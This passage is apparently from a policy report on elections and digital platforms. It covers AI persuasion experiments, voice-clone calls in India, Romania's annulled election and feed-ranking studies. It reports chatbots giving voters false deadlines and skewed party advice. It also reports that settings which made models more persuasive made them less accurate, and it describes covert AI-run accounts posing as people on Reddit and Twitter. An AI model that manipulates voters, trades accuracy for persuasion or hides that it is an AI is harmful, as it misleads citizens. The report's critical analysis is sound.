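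*Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), by the Berlin civil liberties group Liberties, concluded that the bans had moved attempts to influence voters into less visible channels without reducing them. This seems right about the attempts but too pessimistic about their reach. The paper's main example, a pro-government organization named the National Resistance Movement, spent an estimated €200,000 or more on 183 ads in the months after the ban, whereas Fidesz and its affiliates had previously spent about €1 million every month. Fidesz also tried to replace ads with organized supporters, about 60,000 of them in one Facebook group, but Political Capital found that this had only a modest effect.

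Before Fidesz lost the Hungarian election, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, had suggested in an opinion piece that a ban might help level the field between rich and poor parties. The result is consistent with this but does not prove it.

### Personalized messages in India

In India's 2024 general election, where no such rules applied, campaigns used AI to personalize messages to voters. *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes* (Christopher and Bansal, WIRED, 2024) describes how small studios cloned politicians' voices from recordings, with the politicians' approval. Software then combined each clone with a voter list to produce calls and WhatsApp videos in which the candidate greeted each voter by name. The article gives an estimate of more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began.

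The personalization was limited to a name and a familiar language, which is far less than a psychological profile. Party workers have always greeted voters by name, but AI made it possible to do this millions of times in a few weeks. Some listeners may have believed that the candidate had really called them. Narendra Modi's party also used AI to translate his Hindi speeches into other Indian languages, which widened his audience rather than narrowing it. Nobody has shown how many votes these uses of AI changed.

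### Experiments on AI persuasion

Persily traced the fear of microtargeting to doubt that people can resist messages that play on their emotions. Researchers have now tested this, and the results depend on whether the AI tailors its message, holds a conversation or supplies facts.

Tailoring messages to individual readers has the smallest effect. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used newer tools to revisit the Cambridge Analytica idea of matching political ads to readers' personalities. Across four studies, they showed that ChatGPT could write the matched ads automatically and that people rated matched ads as slightly more persuasive than unmatched ones, though such ratings are easier to shift than opinions.

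Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions directly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They gave GPT-4 personal details about some of their 8,587 participants and had it write a message tailored to each of them. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

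*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message that the model had written. Personalizing the conversation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Instructing the model to fill its case with facts and evidence had a much larger effect. The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

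*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) reports a second set of trials, which dealt with real candidates. Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. The chatbot was much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

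These effects are large by the standards of political advertising, but campaigns are unlikely to repeat them. The researchers paid people to have a political conversation, no opponent responded, and much of the effect had faded a month later. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the difficulty of getting voters' attention. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by ordinary methods, but found the ordinary methods much easier to expand. The chatbot's cost advantage would grow if voters came to chatbots on their own, as many now do for other reasons.

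If these findings hold, limits on personal data address the weakest of the three effects. Such limits still protect privacy and make contradictory promises harder to hide, but they would do little about a chatbot that argues well without any personal data about the voter.

### An audience of one

A minimum audience size has a similar weakness. Suppose a law sets it at 1,000 people. A candidate for mayor wants to tell the 40 families at a village school that she will keep it open, while promising everyone else that she will cut spending. The platform counts the audience beforehand and refuses to run the ad.

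The candidate then puts a chatbot on her website. A father types that he is worried about the school, and the chatbot spends ten minutes explaining why she will save it. The next visitor complains about taxes and reads about her tax cuts. Each conversation reaches one voter, but the chatbot is open to the whole town, so there is no selected audience to count under the law.

Disclosure is also difficult. The commissioners wanted platforms to publish the ad, but the chatbot writes something new for every visitor, and publishing the conversations would violate voters' privacy. Requiring the campaign to publish its instructions to the chatbot would be more practical. The European Union's definition of political advertising might already cover the mayor's chatbot, since it includes messages that political actors produce in-house and spread by any means. It probably does not cover a general-purpose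 assistant that the father consults on his own.

### The single answer

Persily anticipated part of this in the framing paper's chapter on emerging problems, where he warned about voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Home. A voice assistant gives one answer instead of the dozens of links a search engine offers, so a user who gets a wrong or biased answer sees no alternatives. He feared that a few companies would supply much of what citizens know about politics, including how to vote.

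He was right about the problem, though it has arisen on screens rather than on the device he had in mind. Chatbots give single answers, and Google now places AI summaries above its links. In a 2025 study of American users' browsing, the Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and 15% when none did. They followed a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

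AI assistants gave poor answers to election questions in 2024. For *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) had election officials and other experts grade five leading models on questions that voters might ask. The experts rated about half the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. None of the models mentioned that Texas bans campaign clothing at the polls. The testers used developer interfaces, so ordinary users may have had somewhat better answers. But that August, five American secretaries of state complained that Grok, the chatbot on X, was giving false ballot deadlines after Biden left the race. X then had Grok direct users with election questions to an official voting site.

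Those error rates come from models that companies have since replaced, and current assistants can look up a deadline before answering. They also resisted conspiracy theories well in the Brennan Center's tests. Biased advice may be harder to fix than a wrong date. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority asked four chatbots which party best suited various voter profiles. In 56% of cases, they put one of the same two parties first, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom or the GreenLeft–Labour alliance, even though the profiles covered many more parties. The authority advised people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote.

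## Algorithmic amplification and automated accounts

### How fake popularity becomes real

A social media feed holds far more posts than anyone will read, so their order largely determines what people see. The Kofi Annan Commission's final report attributed that order to the advertising business. Platforms earn money by holding attention, and their ranking systems learn from what users click on and share. Vivid, emotional posts hold attention best, which gives lies an edge over news, because a liar can design a story to provoke people without having to stick to what happened.

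Fake accounts exploit the same process. For example, a consultant who controls 500 accounts could post a video attacking a candidate and have the accounts like, share and comment on it within minutes. The ranking system treats this activity as a sign of interest and shows the video to some real users. If enough of them react, it shows the video to more, and the video can keep spreading without the fake accounts. The commissioners warned that such networks could push fringe ideas into the newsfeeds of moderate users. Persily had described the same tactic in the framing paper, where he estimated that bots made up more than a tenth of Twitter accounts in the United States.

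In a 2018 *Science* study that Persily cited, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported that false stories traveled faster than true ones on Twitter. They also found that bots spread both at about the same rate, so the difference came from people. Removing every bot would prevent their use to fake popularity, but false stories would probably still travel faster.

### The dispute over radicalization

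The commissioners were much less sure that ranking makes people more extreme. Journalists had accused YouTube of leading viewers to ever more radical videos. The commissioners cited one study that found a slight bias of this kind and another that concluded that extremist videos had multiplied because viewers wanted them. They called the research inconclusive because it is hard to separate people who look for extreme material from people who see it only because an algorithm showed it to them, and because the platforms had not shared the data that might answer the question. Researchers could not even tell whether YouTube's recent changes to its recommendations had made a difference.

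However, the commissioners also cited evidence that social media can show people a wider range of political views than traditional news does, because distant relatives and old colleagues post too. A more varied feed would not necessarily reduce polarization, since in other research they cited, partisans became more polarized after seeing opposing views. Their thesis that social media intensifies existing divisions therefore did not depend on proof that algorithms radicalize users.

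### Recommendations 9, 12 and 13

In Recommendation 9, the commissioners asked governments to compel platforms to share privacy-protected data with certified academic institutions. Researchers could then check algorithms for bias toward extremism and study how social media affects polarization. The same recommendation would require platforms to label automated accounts or face fines.

The commissioners preferred labels to a ban on anonymous accounts because they considered anonymity essential to democracy. It protects people who criticize governments that do not respect their rights. They saw the danger in combining anonymity with automation, which lets one person pose as a crowd. A label would show readers that some of the accounts were automated without exposing anyone's name. Persily pointed to a similar new California law, which barred the use of undisclosed bots to influence elections.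 Dishonest operators will not declare their bots under either approach, so platforms have to find the bots first. Labels also do not address accounts run by people who are paid to post.

In Recommendation 12, the commissioners called for an early warning system for moderation, with human review of posts that reach "a certain level of virality". They didn't give a number for that threshold. Because they also wrote that it is too late to respond once a post has gone viral, the threshold would have to be low for the system to work, and people would have to review a great many posts.

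Persily's section on "delay" had described a more detailed scheme proposed by Krishna Bharat, the founder of Google News. Software would look for stories that were spreading unusually fast and check whether they were politically charged, whether new or discredited websites were behind them, and whether any credible outlet had picked them up. Suspicious stories would go to human reviewers, and the platform would pause their spread for a few hours, or a day at most. Much later, the platform would reveal which stories it had held back, so that outsiders could look for bias.

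Recommendation 12 includes neither the pause nor the later disclosure. Without a pause, a false story keeps spreading while somebody checks it. But a pause could stop a true story from spreading on the last day of a campaign, and disclosure months later would not help the candidate who lost.

In Recommendation 13, the commissioners proposed a standing coalition of platforms that would meet regularly and act together against disinformation and hate speech, as companies already did against terrorism and child exploitation. The 2024 accord on deceptive AI content came closest to this proposal, but it was temporary. The comparison with terrorism is imperfect because once one company has identified a beheading video, others can block the same file automatically, whereas companies often cannot agree on whether a political claim is a lie, and the people making it can reword it.

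### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election tested most of these ideas. Călin Georgescu, an independent, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote, although polls had given little sign of it. He had declared no campaign spending.

*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the preliminary evidence about his TikTok campaign into three tactics. A coordinated network of accounts generated fake engagement, which also led TikTok to suggest searches about him. Influencers took part in at least one undisclosed campaign that promoted an unnamed ideal candidate. Supporters used TikTok's livestream gifts, which viewers buy with real money, to amplify political content without disclosing it as advertising.

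On 2 December, after a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes containing allegations of TikTok manipulation, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). Romania's domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. The court unanimously annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the runoff, when Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

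*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarizes the judges' grounds for the annulment. The judges said that one candidate had gained from the misuse of platform algorithms and from preferential treatment on social media. Material promoting him lacked the marks that Romanian law requires on election advertising, and his declaration of zero spending contradicted the intelligence notes. They also cited the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence".

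The claim that an algorithm distorted the vote is harder to prove than the other grounds. Investigators can check campaign money against bank records, and anyone can see whether a video carries an election mark. To prove algorithmic distortion, investigators would need to know how many people saw Georgescu's videos only because of fake engagement. TikTok, which denied favoring him, holds that data.

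#### What investigators have found

Most of what has emerged since concerns money. On 9 October 2026, prosecutors indicted the businessman Bogdan Peșchir on 874 counts of bribing voters (Ilie, 2026, *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*). According to transcripts from the case file, he offered money and methods for pushing pro-Georgescu livestreams to the top of TikTok's rankings (Mediafax, 2026, *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou*). Peșchir's defense is that he donated without asking anyone for political support in return (Buciu, 2026, *Mecanismul de influențare a alegătorilor pus la cale de „Regele TikTok-ului*). No court has yet ruled on the charges.

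The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, had paid for part of the influencer campaign, the ads about an ideal candidate. The party said somebody had altered its campaign without its consent. Transcripts covered by Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, likewise describe a campaign for Ciucă that others diverted and adapted to help Georgescu.

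There is less public evidence for the claim of foreign direction. Goanta and colleagues noted that the intelligence agencies had not explained how they investigated TikTok, while journalists could study the platform only from outside. TikTok reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, but the number of networks is weak evidence of how many voters they reached.

Much of Georgescu's support was clearly real. The authorities barred him from the May 2025 rerun, and George Simion, a nationalist who campaigned as his ally, won about 41% in the first round before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Anger at the annulment may have increased that vote, but manipulated rankings alone could hardly have produced it. Most likely, paid promotion and fake engagement brought an obscure candidate to the attention of voters who were already receptive to him. This is close to what the commissioners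 predicted for a distrustful country.

AI-generated content was not shown to have affected the result. Dobrescu's summary includes the judges' mention of artificial intelligence but no example, and none of the three tactics that Goanta and colleagues list depends on synthetic media. AI mattered mainly through TikTok's recommendation system.

#### Objections to the annulment

Georgescu called the accusations unsubstantiated and complained that he had no chance to answer them or appeal. Agence Europe's *On suspicion of manipulation of TikTok network* reported that the centrist Elena Lasconi, who was due to face him in the runoff, also criticized the decision. She stood to benefit from a quick vote against a weakened opponent, but she also had an interest in stopping him.

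Georgescu then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his application inadmissible in *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). The judges reasoned that the European Convention's right to free elections covers elections to legislatures, and that Romania's president is not part of one. They therefore did not decide whether the annulment was justified.

In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, accepted as a general matter that a court may cancel an election in exceptional circumstances, including over online campaigning. But it advised against relying solely on classified intelligence, which outsiders cannot verify. This lack of verification is the most serious objection to what happened in Romania. The public could read the allegations in the declassified notes, but nobody could test them, and the court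 reversed its confirmation of the result within four days. The judges faced a dilemma, because a winner would have taken office long before a full investigation ended. Still, unreported spending was a stronger basis for their decision than the effect of algorithms, which nobody had measured.

#### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over Romania's election in December 2024, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Two years later it has announced no finding. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in October 2026 that officials were still asking TikTok for evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In an interview a month earlier, Regnier had named AI-generated content, bots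 and biased recommendations as risks that the law requires platforms to manage before elections, but he did not present them as findings about Romania (Păcuraru, *Comisia Europeană confirmă că ancheta împotriva TikTok privind alegerile din România*, 2026).

European officials have moved faster in other cases against TikTok. In February they found preliminarily that features such as endless scrolling broke the law, a finding TikTok rejected as baseless (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the European Commission announced a second preliminary finding, about recommendations that keep showing users material on sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Both cases concern users' health rather than elections.

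### Experiments on feeds

Researchers now have better evidence on feed ranking than the commissioners had. The largest experiments ran during the 2020 US election, in a project by Meta and outside academics that grew partly out of Persily's Social Science One. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political views and their feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

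In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This did not reduce polarization either. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking system around the election to limit misinformation, so the ordinary feed used for comparison may have contained less misinformation than usual. An experiment that changes a few people's feeds also cannot show how politics would differ if nobody had ever had a ranked feed.

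Later research has partly answered the question about YouTube on which the commissioners' two sources disagreed. In four experiments published in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues had nearly 9,000 people use an imitation of YouTube with recommendations tilted toward one political side. The tilt affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Each person used the site only briefly, so the experiments cannot rule out a slow change over months or years.

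Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the first part of the commissioners' argument, that ranking for attention favors emotive posts. They compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked to those in the chronological feed.

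Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy affect people's feelings toward that party. During the 2024 US campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find these posts and, for ten days, moved them up or down in some users' feeds. They did this without X's permission or data. Seeing fewer of the posts warmed users' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The researchers compared the shift to about three years of change in American opinion, but the effect is still small, and nobody knows how long it would last.

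*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, may explain why the Meta experiments found so little effect. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved toward conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way did not shift in the opposite direction. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. If Facebook works similarly, turning off its ranking in 2020 came too late to undo the effects of years of use. Neither switch on X changed how people felt about the opposing party.

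The commissioners were right to separate amplification from polarization. A ranked feed can favor angry posts and shift some opinions without making people hate their opponents more, though a change aimed specifically at hostile posts can affect that hatred a little.

TikTok, the platform at issue in Romania, is harder to judge. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports an audit of what the app recommended, which is not evidence of what viewers came to believe. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that such audits are hard to reproduce and quickly go out of date. The user experiments above are also limited because they all studied Americans.

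### Data for researchers

The Digital Services Act comes close to the data-sharing part of Recommendation 9. Under its Article 40, approved researchers can request a large platform's internal data to study "systemic risks", including risks to elections. Goanta and colleagues describe the procedure. A researcher applies to a national regulator, describing the project, the risk and the data requested. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, usually Ireland, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, and mediation may follow before it provides any data.

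The procedure requires researchers to specify the data they want, but only the platform knows what it holds. In Romania's case, they would want to know which accounts engaged with Georgescu's videos early on and how that engagement affected later recommendations. Goanta and colleagues also feared that applications would overwhelm the few regulators responsible for most platforms.

This route opened only in October 2025, almost a year after Romania's vote. A separate duty to let researchers collect public posts took effect earlier, but platforms resisted it. The European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over this access in October 2025, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The right to internal data covers only risks within the EU, so a Kenyan or Indian researcher cannot use it to study an election at home. The commissioners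 had complained about the lack of platform data on Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### Accounts run by language models

Networks of automated accounts used to be easier to detect because they posted the same words at the same time. A language model can give each account its own phrasing and let it hold a conversation, which removes one of the easiest clues. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found the accounts because some had accidentally posted the model's refusals, in which it described itself as an AI. Existing detection software could not reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones, and a more careful operator would have filtered out the refusals.

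In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI-run accounts post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They reported that no user had suggested that AI wrote the comments. The forum's moderators condemned the experiment as unethical, and the researchers did not publish the results.

Platforms still have other clues to automated accounts, such as shared internet addresses, accounts created in batches and groups that always promote the same posts. Better language models do not remove these clues, because they do not depend on the writing. Operators also need accounts that survive long enough to gain followers, and writing well is not enough to achieve that. Language models have clearly made single accounts harder to recognize. It is less certain that they have made whole networks harder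 to find, because outsiders mainly see the networks that have been caught.

If bots become much harder to detect, labeling them will fail and platforms may want every user to prove their identity, which the commissioners hoped to avoid. Steven Adler and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2024, a digital credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing who they are. An institution would have to issue the credential, and in many countries the obvious candidate is the government that anonymous users are hiding from.
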